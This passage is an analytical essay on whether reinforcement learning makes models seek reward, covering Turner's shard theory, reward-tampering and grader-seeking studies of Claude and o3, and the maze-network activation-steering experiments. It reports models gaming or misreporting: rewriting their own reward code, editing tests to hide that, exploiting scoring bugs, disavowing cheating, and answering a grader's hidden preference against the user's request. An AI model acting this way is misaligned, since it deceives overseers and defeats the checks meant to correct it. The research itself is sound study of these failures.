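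The conditions exclude much of what had made Turner less sceptical. Both forecasts exclude reward optimizers built on purpose, the kind he thought easy to make. The stricter forecast also excludes models that act out a stereotype. Removing all text about AI from the pretraining data would do more than that, because the model would probably begin reinforcement learning with no concept of an AI's reward. Turner had assumed this situation in 2022, and his withdrawn argument still has some force there.

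Turner separated the forecasts from his two other 2022 claims. He said that even if someone trained a reward optimizer, it would still be false that reward is by definition the optimization target, and reward functions in realistic settings would still not represent goals.

### An attempt to bring about reward tampering

The experiment Turner relied on most was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. The final task, which the model was not trained on, gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. Denison and colleagues tested whether learning the smaller dishonesties would lead the model to rewrite that code.

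Turner wrote that Claude modified its reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken, and he took this as exactly what his essay had predicted. Denison and colleagues reported a higher count of 45 cases in 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of these, the model also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. Turner's figure is close to this smaller number, which leaves out most of the cases that the paper counted as tampering.

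But the larger number probably overstates the problem. A LessWrong reader who went through the transcripts pointed out that the paper counted any edit to the function that computed the reward. Claude had made some of these edits for sensible reasons unrelated to seeking reward, which it had explained to the user. Tampering was therefore very rare on any reasonable count, and Turner's mistake, if it was one, doesn't affect his conclusion much. The experiment also tested only tampering, which is a more serious limitation. Turner acknowledged that reward optimization also includes choosing ordinary actions because they bring the most reward, and that nobody had experimental data on this.

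*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a later experiment on models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It reports that training gave the models a wide range of cheating strategies, tied to particular contexts, and a light drive to use them rather than make honest attempts. The models sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but they did not develop a general disposition to misbehave, and their training generalized very little beyond seeking success or reward where it was fairly easy to get. This is closer to shard theory's picture of many context-dependent influences than to a single overriding desire for reward, although the drive to cheat is more general than a collection of separate tricks.

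### Whether models pursue the grader

Evidence that models think about their graders began to accumulate before Turner's second essay. In April 2025, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian argued in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* that older systems had usually found their hacks by accident, while recent models often reasoned about how someone would evaluate them and deliberately took bad actions, sometimes in several steps, to get a high reward. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

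Turner had a reasonable answer to evidence of this kind. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs reason in its pretraining text. It may also want reward as a means to another goal, or value reward for its own sake. Turner had argued in 2022 against only the last of these possibilities. The written reasoning doesn't show which of them is true. In the LessWrong version of his essay, Turner concluded that language models are not trying to literally maximize their reward signals. The more cautious version on his own website adds "as best we can tell" and notes that models sometimes state that they want high reward.

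*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), written for OpenAI, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. It reports that such reasoning increased in o3 and newer OpenAI models during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, which is training aimed at performance rather than safety. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

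A model could reason about its grader's preferences and then ignore them, or follow them without mentioning them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore devised a test that does not depend on what the model writes. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), expresses this as the counterfactual question of whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed something different about the grader.

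To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that presented a claim as true. They used fine-tuning rather than prompting because models may not accept claims made in a prompt. They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority prefers the longer for-loop. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

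The opposition is important. A model that had read only that graders like list comprehensions might start using them because it assumed that users liked them too, or just because it had read so much about them. When an authority with the opposite preference is present, the model has to take a side. The measure is

grader gap = rate(f | grader prefers f, authority prefers not-f) − rate(f | grader prefers not-f, authority prefers f)

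where f is a feature such as the use of list comprehensions, and the rate is how often the model's output shows f instead of its opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On three neutral matters of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the training had not made the model more responsive to authority in general.

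They found the same pattern in honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honest failure or that they reward completing the task by any means, while the early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less.

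Results from models trained to behave in particular ways support the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, and this training raised its average grader gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had developed a weaker tendency to hack. Højmark and colleagues also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

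This is the most substantial evidence against Turner's expectations, because it links greater sensitivity to the grader to reinforcement learning itself. It does not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues said that their definition does not separate a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval as a means, perhaps to avoid modification. A model might also treat the grader as the best guide to what the task is. A large gap shows that the grader influences the model, but not that the grader matters more to it than everything else.

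Højmark and colleagues considered two findings from Anthropic consistent with the trend they had measured in o3, though these findings concern awareness of grading rather than reward-seeking itself. According to them, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

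In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant attributed a model's incoherent behaviour to miscellaneous habits that had presumably been useful in training and no longer were, rather than to the pursuit of reward. Another replied that this view was empirically wrong and predicted the behaviour of successive models worse than reward-seeking did. The evidence from o3 favours the second participant, at least for that model, because old habits alone would not explain why its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

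### How well the defence holds

Turner's defence depends on the 2022 essay having been about reward optimization from the start. Much of its text supports him. Its opening quotation and its reward-button example both concern the reward signal itself, and it claimed that agents would not "intrinsically and primarily" value that signal. Turner also recalled that he had been joining a debate in which prominent writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, seemed to him to be forecasting disaster on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition. As further evidence, he pointed out that although he was well known for citing the essay, he did not cite it in reply when the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that the diamond proposal did not explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification.

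The defence is harder to reconcile with Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose a unit test contains a mistake, so that a correct program fails and an incorrect one passes. A model that reliably and knowingly writes the incorrect program in such cases has chosen reward without the task. Under a literal reading of that definition, it could be a reward optimizer, but in Turner's later terms it is only gaming the specification.

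In an almost equally simple example from Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint from capabilities-focused training was asked for a random odd number, but the request included a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This is the choice Turner described with his pizza example, and the model made it without altering the reward mechanism, though one transcript can't show that a model behaves this way reliably.

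Turner's best reply is that the definition was meant to support a claim about motives. He made a similar point when he commented on another group's results, saying that the AI was optimizing for things like passing the tests, not for reward in his sense. This reply works for the faulty unit test, since a model may have learned to treat passing tests as the task. It works less well for the odd number, because the user had stated the task plainly and the model ignored it to satisfy the grader. The 2022 essay did distinguish wanting reward from gaming a task, but it did not draw the exact boundary that Turner drew in 2025.

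It is also unclear whether anyone can observe the motives this argument appeals to. Turner admitted that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI acted as it did. The test with contrasting beliefs helps partly, by separating models that care what the grader thinks from models that don't. Beyond that, the evidence is unclear. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* treats distinguishing instrumental from terminal reward-seeking as an unsolved problem, and considers the instrumental kind far more worrying. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question touching on reward with long, nested speculation about what its overseers would want it to think they wanted, producing transcripts that would support nearly any interpretation.

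This uncertainty weakens both the case against Turner and his claim that the evidence so far supports him. If nobody can yet measure whether a model values reward for its own sake, the rarity of tampering in one 2024 experiment is weak evidence for a general claim about motives. Turner could answer that his forecasts avoid the problem because they predict what a system does when it has to choose, not why it does it.

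Some readers doubted that the difference mattered. One argued that specification gaming is a weak form of reward optimization, and that the two differ only when an AI can overwrite its reward directly. It presumably could not do so after deployment, when there is no reward signal. Another reader thought the difference would change a developer's plans considerably, because if a model's goal were reward, the developer would have more reason to protect the reward function and less reason to worry that the model had learned some unrelated goal. This reader added that systems that keep learning after deployment might still have a reward signal.

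A third reader took a position between Turner and his critics. This reader thought that models like o3 come close to wanting to solve the task by any means, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The models would probably not seize the reward mechanism if they could, the reader thought, and they seem to have this desire only in certain kinds of coding. But if the trend continued, the reader expected it to make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons a pure reward optimizer would.

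The main forecast could resolve no even if a model followed its grader against the wishes of its users and developers in nearly every test, as long as the model never interfered with the reward signal. It would also resolve no if a model tampered with its reward in 30 per cent of tasks, though that would alarm almost everyone. The forecast requires interference with the reward signal, whereas Turner's own account of reward optimization also includes choosing ordinary actions for the sake of reward. The results from o3 do not meet this condition, because Højmark and colleagues measured which preferences the model followed and did not test whether it would tamper with its reward.

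Turner has a fair answer to part of this. He claimed in 2022 that reward would not be an agent's *primary* value, so occasional reward-seeking should not be enough to refute him. The condition about interference also keeps every hardcoded unit test from counting as a refutation, and the condition about origin is needed to make the forecast about what reinforcement learning produces unprompted. The main forecast can be refuted. A laboratory could take a late checkpoint like those of o3, put the code that computes its reward within reach on a wide range of tasks, and count how often it changes the code when doing the task honestly would earn nothing. The stricter forecast is much harder to refute, since the most direct test requires pretraining a capable model on text that never mentions AI.

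## The maze experiment as a test of context-dependent goals

In early 2023, Team Shard looked for evidence that trained networks have several goals, each active in its own contexts. The team studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it for a study of goal misgeneralization, and Team Shard chose it because it sometimes competently headed for something other than the cheese.

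### The network and the decision square

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. At every step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. It has no memory from one step to the next. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the team's eventual paper on the work, reports that Langosco and colleagues trained the network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

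The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the mouse always started at the bottom left. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block at the top right, and by the end the mouse reached it in nearly every episode. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere. The mouse went to the cheese in some of the new mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and headed toward the top-right corner.

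This is close to Turner's informal example of a maze agent, with the corner in place of the right-hand side and the cheese in place of the red exit. In the training mazes, the cheese was so near the corner that an agent could do well by seeking the cheese, by heading for the corner and then looking around, or by some mixture of the two.

Even in the new mazes, most squares don't help to tell whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, a mouse seeking either one will walk the same way. Otherwise the two routes run together for a while and then split at what the team called the decision square. The mouse's move there shows which influence prevailed, much as Turner's choice between pizza and reward was supposed to show what an agent wants.

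To show that the mouse's goals depended on context, the team had to find features of the maze that predicted whether it would go to the cheese or the corner. A mouse that chose at random at every fork would also sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Forecasts made before the results

Around the start of March 2023, after the first phase of experiments but before the results were public, Turner invited readers to predict them. He posted a questionnaire as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and promised to share the results whether or not they matched his hunches.

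Readers were asked to divide their credence among three possibilities: the network had a single objective that it planned over, several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either. Five respondents gave figures. Four put 10 per cent or less on a single objective, and the fifth put 80 per cent on it. Of the four, one put 60 per cent on several contextual goals, and the other three thought something weirder was most likely.

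The team later concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals, so most respondents had apparently chosen the wrong answer. But nobody had defined the boundary between "several contextual goals" and "something weirder", and the team was the judge. Another question asked whether the team would *conclude* that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the corner. Instead of giving a percentage, one respondent wrote that the team could conclude what it wanted. Five others gave probabilities between 60 and 85 per cent. Outsiders therefore roughly expected the finding that a mouse trained this way would be drawn to both places, although one of the five had talked to the team and warned that the answers might be slightly spoiled.

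In an appendix, the team asked which distances would affect how often the mouse took the cheese, after controlling for the others. The respondent who answered most fully predicted that the mouse would take the cheese more often when each of three distances was shorter, giving 70 per cent to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, 73 per cent to the number of steps between them, and 90 per cent to the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square. The team found all three effects, though the first is shaky. The respondent was most confident, at 92 per cent, about the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square, but the team found no sign of that effect after controlling for the other distances.

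A network trained with PPO has two outputs. The policy head gives the probability of each action, and the value head estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. Turner's questionnaire asked how often the policy's most probable action would lead to the position that the value head rated highest. If the heads often disagreed, the network would be acting against its own estimate of future reward, which would be directly relevant to Turner's argument about reward. Respondents differed widely, with one giving a 65 per cent chance that the heads would agree at 95 per cent or more of the decision squares in test mazes, and another giving 15 per cent.

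The team did not publish the answer in its main accounts of the work, which were a post in March, a reanalysis in April and the paper in October. The March post said that Ulisse Mini, one of the team, had been computing the agreement between the heads. The accounts also do not report whether a little retraining would have produced a pure cheese-seeker. When a reader asked how often the mouse reached cheese placed in the top-left and bottom-right of the largest mazes, the team replied that it did not have answers to everything and had included some questions to avoid giving away its findings.

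Team members had also recorded their own forecasts during the project, and Turner promised to post them in a retrospective. None of the three accounts includes these forecasts, apart from a few that Turner quoted, mostly about editing the network. He later recalled predicting that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the corner, and that it would tend to go to the top-right block and search for cheese once there. Without the full set, outsiders can't tell how often shard theory led the team to right or wrong answers.

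### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

Turner, Peli Grietzer, Mini and two colleagues published the first results on 11 March 2023 in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They had watched the mouse run through many mazes and suspected that three kinds of closeness mattered: between the decision square and the cheese, between the decision square and the corner, and between the cheese and the corner. They measured each in several ways and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the mouse gets the cheese from

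log(p / (1 − p)) = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the maze, and each coefficient β gives the direction and strength of its influence. The team fitted the model on 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 more. Using only four features, it predicted the outcome correctly 83.3 per cent of the time. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1 per cent of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. The four-feature model cut the error rate of that guess by almost half.

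The right-hand column below converts the coefficients to probabilities. If the mouse starts with a 50 per cent chance of getting the cheese, the column shows its chance after one feature rises by one unit on the regression's scale.

| Distance | Coefficient | Probability of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | 25% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | 35% |
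| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | 6% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 block, straight line | +1.326 | 79% |

The strongest influence was how near the cheese was to the corner. In one maze the mouse detoured four squares on its way to the top right to pick up cheese, while in another it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

The second row of the table mattered most to Turner. Before the project began, he had proposed one behavioural test of whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's behaviour after controlling for walking distance. He based the test on the idea that a shard is most active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. In training, the rewarded moves toward cheese were nearly always toward cheese that was close by in the picture. A cheese-shard formed this way should respond to cheese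 that *looks* close, even if a wall makes the walk long.

A simple planner that discounts later rewards should not care about this. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at C and the corner at K, and that they are m and n steps away. With a discount of γ per step, it should go for the cheese when

γᵐC > γⁿK

If the cheese and the corner are each worth 10 and γ is 0.9, cheese 6 steps away has a discounted value of about 5.3 and a corner 12 steps away about 2.8, so the mouse goes for the cheese. Moving the cheese to the other side of a nearby wall, so that it is two squares away in a straight line but still six steps away through the maze, changes neither value. If this move makes the real mouse more likely to go for the cheese, the mouse is not a planner of this kind.

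The prediction therefore distinguishes the network from a simple planner, but there are reasons other than shard theory to expect the same result. One respondent to the questionnaire predicted that straight-line distance would matter *instead of* walking distance, while reasoning about what a convolutional network learns easily. Filters that detect local patterns might respond more to nearby cheese regardless of how the network was reinforced.

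The mouse picks each move at random according to the policy's probabilities, so a longer walk gives it more chances to go wrong. If it had a 95 per cent chance of making the right move at each step, it would complete about 60 per cent of 10-step walks and about 36 per cent of 20-step walks without error, even if its goal of reaching the cheese were equally strong in both cases. The team therefore edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and looked only at the first move from the decision square. The mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese, so the effect of walking distance isn't just an accumulation of mistakes.

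### The reanalysis

The team had expected a mouse far from the corner to be less interested in cheese, because its situation was less like those in training, but the fourth coefficient in the table had the opposite sign. A reader pointed out that even the signs of coefficients can mislead when features are strongly correlated. Walking distance and straight-line distance to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886.

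Grietzer and Turner therefore repeated the analysis in April. They ran the mouse through 10,000 fresh mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and met their other conditions. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, which became the new baseline. They tried 11 features one at a time, and six beat the baseline. They combined the six and looked for features whose coefficients kept the same sign over 2,000 random divisions of the data. The three that did were the two distances from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. On their own, these three predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time.

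Used alone, the distance from the decision square to the top-right block predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The team concluded that the odd sign of its coefficient had been a statistical artefact, as they had suspected in March.

The evidence is not equally strong for the three remaining factors. Mini and colleagues left out each one in turn. Accuracy fell from 82.4 per cent to 75.9 without the distance from cheese to corner, to 81.9 without walking distance, and to 81.7 without the straight-line distance to the cheese. The last drop amounts to about seven mazes in a validation set of some 1,050. Results from hand-edited mazes also support the role of walking distance, but edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

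On a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The team told readers of the March post about this failure and said it did not know the cause. Turner's main regret about the post was making the effect of distance one of its headline results. The October paper is less candid. It states that the conclusions held on another set of 10,000 mazes, does not mention this exception, and describes the network's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

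As a further check, Mini and colleagues ran the three-feature regression on other networks from a set of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese confined to a top-right block of a different size, from 1×1 to 15×15. They excluded the networks trained on the two smallest blocks, which did not pursue cheese outside the corner region, and used about 550 mazes for each of the remaining 13. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the walking distance to it was greater or when the cheese was farther from the corner. Greater straight-line distance to the cheese made the mouse less likely to go for it in nine networks, made no difference in three, and made it slightly more likely in one. In the six networks trained on blocks from 9×9 to 14×14, the coefficient for straight-line distance was within 0.15 of zero.

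This pattern is at least compatible with Turner's reasoning, since a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese at many distances would have less reason to respond only to cheese that looks close. However, the 15×15 network, with a coefficient of −0.402, does not fit the pattern, and samples of 550 mazes are small. Grietzer and Turner acknowledged in April that their procedure was not rigorous. A statistician had told them that no rigorous method was practical in their situation, and they held off from strong conclusions until they better understood the network's internal workings. They were strongly confident that walking distance and the cheese's closeness to the corner influenced the mouse, but only weakly confident in the effect Turner had predicted.

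### Several goals or one utility function

The team came to think that two goals were too few to explain the mouse's behavior. In the first maze of the team's numbered series, the mouse settles well below the top-right block and reaches neither the corner nor the cheese. For some time the team had treated such cases as exceptions to a rule about corners and cheese, and it decided the rule was wrong only shortly before publishing. The mouse usually has some tendency to go to the top right, but in several mazes it ends up elsewhere on the right-hand side, and nobody worked out exactly why.

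Grietzer and Turner concluded more broadly that a shard description fits the network better than a utility function does. They agreed that *some* utility function might reproduce the mouse's choices, but objected that it would have to combine walking distances and straight-line distances in a strange way. A shard description explains this combination by saying that each tendency is strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. Grietzer and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities changed as it moved through a single maze, in which case no fixed ranking of outcomes would describe it. Statistics from decision squares can't settle this, because they record only one position in each maze.

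They also supplied the best objection to their own view. Suppose that each turn the mouse receives some value for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for sharing a square with the cheese. Suppose also that it discounts the future and does not know that touching the cheese ends the game. For example, let being d squares from the corner be worth 1/(1 + d) a turn and the cheese 0.8. Sitting in the corner then brings 1 a turn. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, sitting on it brings 0.8 + 0.33, or about 1.13, so the mouse prefers the cheese. If the cheese is nine squares away, sitting on it brings 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.9, so the mouse prefers the corner. Discounting makes it less willing to walk a long way to either.

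This mouse has one fairly simple utility function, and it shows both effects the team was confident about. The only effect it does not explain is the influence of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, and that effect disappeared in the second batch. The case for preferring shards to utility functions therefore depends heavily on the weakest of the three statistical results. Grietzer and Turner doubted that a model of this kind would predict the mouse's behaviour in detail, but said it deserved a fair test. Neither they nor the October paper reported fitting one.

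### What Turner took the result to support

A reader of the March post liked the work but could not see what it had to do with shard theory, beyond the name of the team. Turner answered with a list of claims that he thought the result bore on:

- Agents will have multiple goals, activated by context.
- People can predict which goals a situation will activate from the past reinforcement events that resemble it.
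- Each goal consists of subshards that people can influence separately.
- It is more profitable to think of agents this way than as optimizing a fixed objective.
- People can predict which goals an agent will form from its schedule of reinforcement.

"So—we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them," he wrote. The behavioural evidence supports the first claim for this network, if a tendency to head competently for a certain place counts as a "goal". It gives some support to the second, since cheese near the corner, where the mouse had always found it, attracted the mouse far more than cheese elsewhere. The evidence for the claim about subshards comes from edits to the network's activations. Whether the shard view is more useful depends partly on what it led the team to try.

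Predicting goals from a schedule of reinforcement is the most ambitious item on the list, and it was also Udell's test of success for the whole theory. The 15 networks were well suited to this test because they differed in where the cheese was placed during training, but Langosco and colleagues had already measured the effect, so it was too late for the team to predict it. When the cheese was always in one square during training, the mouse learned to go to that square and ignore cheese elsewhere. Mice trained with cheese placed across a wider area found it more often.

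Turner also argued that the result falsified the most confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects very strongly for goals that maximize reward in training. The network had learned something like a goal of going to the top-right block, which does not maximize reward because the mouse still has to find the cheese when it gets there. He thought that if reward took absolute priority, this training would have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

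That last step doesn't follow, because in training a mouse that heads for the top right and takes the cheese once it is close earns as much reward as one that seeks cheese everywhere. The network did collect nearly all the available reward, so its behaviour in new mazes is compatible with strong selection for reward. The result does count against the idea that training must select a *single* goal that would earn all the reward by itself. A reader doubted that anyone held the view Turner was attacking. The reader argued that if reward determined which network training produced, and a network's built-in leanings only broke ties, training would nearly always produce networks that simply memorized their training data, which nobody predicts.

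### Whether stronger agents would look the same

More generally, a commenter on the April analysis thought the maze network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents, which might learn an explicit pathfinding method like those in programming textbooks. The commenter predicted that as performance improved, describing the system as a cheese-finder would become both simpler and more accurate than describing its shards. They expected this to happen at or even below human-level ability, and not only in mazes.

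Turner denied that the network was weak. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer, so it had more capacity than it needed. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner also distinguished basing decisions on predicted consequences, which he thought shard-based agents could do very well, from searching in every situation for whatever best satisfies one fixed objective. He said he would bet on the shard view, which he thought already described both GPT-4 and humans better.

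In his other reply, Turner said he thought it basically impossible for this network to learn an explicit search, because search is very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. This reply supports the commenter's case more than his own. If he was right, the maze network lacked a single planner partly because of the design Langosco and colleagues chose, so the result is weaker evidence about what reward tends to produce in networks that could have learned either a planner or a collection of context-dependent habits.

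The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its world and uses that model to help train its policy. The commenter would bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would get the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes, and gave a 20 per cent chance to more than 99 per cent. Turner expected the agent to learn faster but still to miss the cheese sometimes. He would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99 per cent. The commenter offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, and Turner offered to study the algorithm and name his odds. The exchange ended without agreed terms or a result.

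The commenter predicted that a slightly more varied training regime would produce a pure cheese-finder, and guessed that the 15×15 network got the cheese more than 95 per cent of the time. Turner looked up the figures and congratulated the commenter on the guess, although he had found a few recordings in which even that mouse went elsewhere. He also agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares throughout the maze, instead of keeping it in one corner, would probably produce something closer to a single cheese-shard that was active everywhere. Both therefore expected the mouse's goals to conflict less as training became more varied. Shard theory can accommodate this, but it means that the conflicting goals in this experiment are partly a product of deliberately narrow training.

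Later work has shown that reinforcement learning can produce a planner inside a small network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network has 1.28 million parameters, about a third as many as the maze network, but it is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next and can keep working on a problem.

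The network's behaviour suggests planning. Early in a level it often paces in circles before touching a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it solved more levels when given extra steps to compute before its first move. They also found channels that represent its upcoming moves, some sooner and some later. Other parts of the network extend a plan square by square and turn it when it meets a wall. If a plan runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and weakens it. Where two directions are possible, the channels for each suppress the other until one wins, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as a sort of value function. They call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

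This supports the commenter's expectation that a different design could learn to plan from reward alone, without a built-in search. Turner had allowed for that possibility when he limited his reply to networks like the one in the maze. The result also fits his view that an agent can plan and still have shards, since planning is a way of reaching goals and doesn't determine how many goals the agent has. Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the Sokoban network chooses among routes, but they report no test that separates two goals that went together in training, as the maze experiment separated the cheese from the corner.

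## Steering networks from the inside

Statistics about the mouse's routes describe only its behavior, so they can't test Turner's claim that people can influence a goal's subshards separately. Team Shard therefore edited the network's activations, the numbers it computes in turning a picture of the maze into a move, and watched how the routes changed. This technique, called activation steering, changes what a network does while it runs without changing its weights.

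### The cheese vector

Turner's first idea was to find out what the presence of cheese adds to the activations, and then take it away. The team gave the network two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network and subtracted the second set from the first. In the team's toy version, this layer has just two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it:

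(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

The difference is the cheese vector. The team then let the mouse move through the maze and subtracted the vector from the activations at every step. If the activations on a later square would have been (0, 0), subtracting (1, 1) made them (−1, −1), and the remaining layers computed a move from the altered numbers. In the real network, the vector has 32,768 entries.

The edit has to work on the starting square, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations are different on every other square, so the same subtraction isn't guaranteed to have the same effect there, but it mostly did. Over 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When the team added random numbers of a similar size instead, the mouse's moves became incoherent, so the cheese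 vector's effect was more specific than general damage to the network.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. The team had first supposed that the vector captured a general motivation to get cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network can detect cheese at a particular location. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only mark cheese that the network could already detect.

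If Grietzer was right, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in the same place, and the team found this to be the case. The vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3, but it worked in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same position as maze 0. Mini and colleagues reported that the vector still works when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes the edited mouse behaved just as it did when the team removed the cheese from the picture. In a few it didn't, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete account of what the vector does.

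Turner also tried the technique on the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had avoided looking at their results, and he forecast an 80 per cent chance that the technique would clearly work on at least seven. In a follow-up post, he reported that it worked on every network that ever detoured to get cheese, although the result was ambiguous for one and messier for another.

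### Channel 55

The 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese, without other visible effects. He and Turner picked out eleven channels by eye, including channel 55, whose activations moved when the cheese moved.

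Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. Turner had a hunch that if he moved the channel's positive values, the mouse would follow. When the team set a single activation elsewhere in the channel to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The result is striking, but it can't count as a prediction that shard theory got right, because Turner, in his excitement, didn't write down a forecast first.

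The edit did not work everywhere. It was most reliable for places near the mouse's usual route from the bottom left to the top right. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the shortest route to a square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These per-step figures make the control look better than it was. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the route without a pause or a detour about 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 per cent. The mouse could still arrive after a wrong turn, and the averages mix easy squares with nearly unreachable ones. With a subset of the channels edited, P fell from about 0.9 for squares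 on the usual route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it.

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did. Mini and colleagues concluded that, outside the eleven channels, the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not identified.

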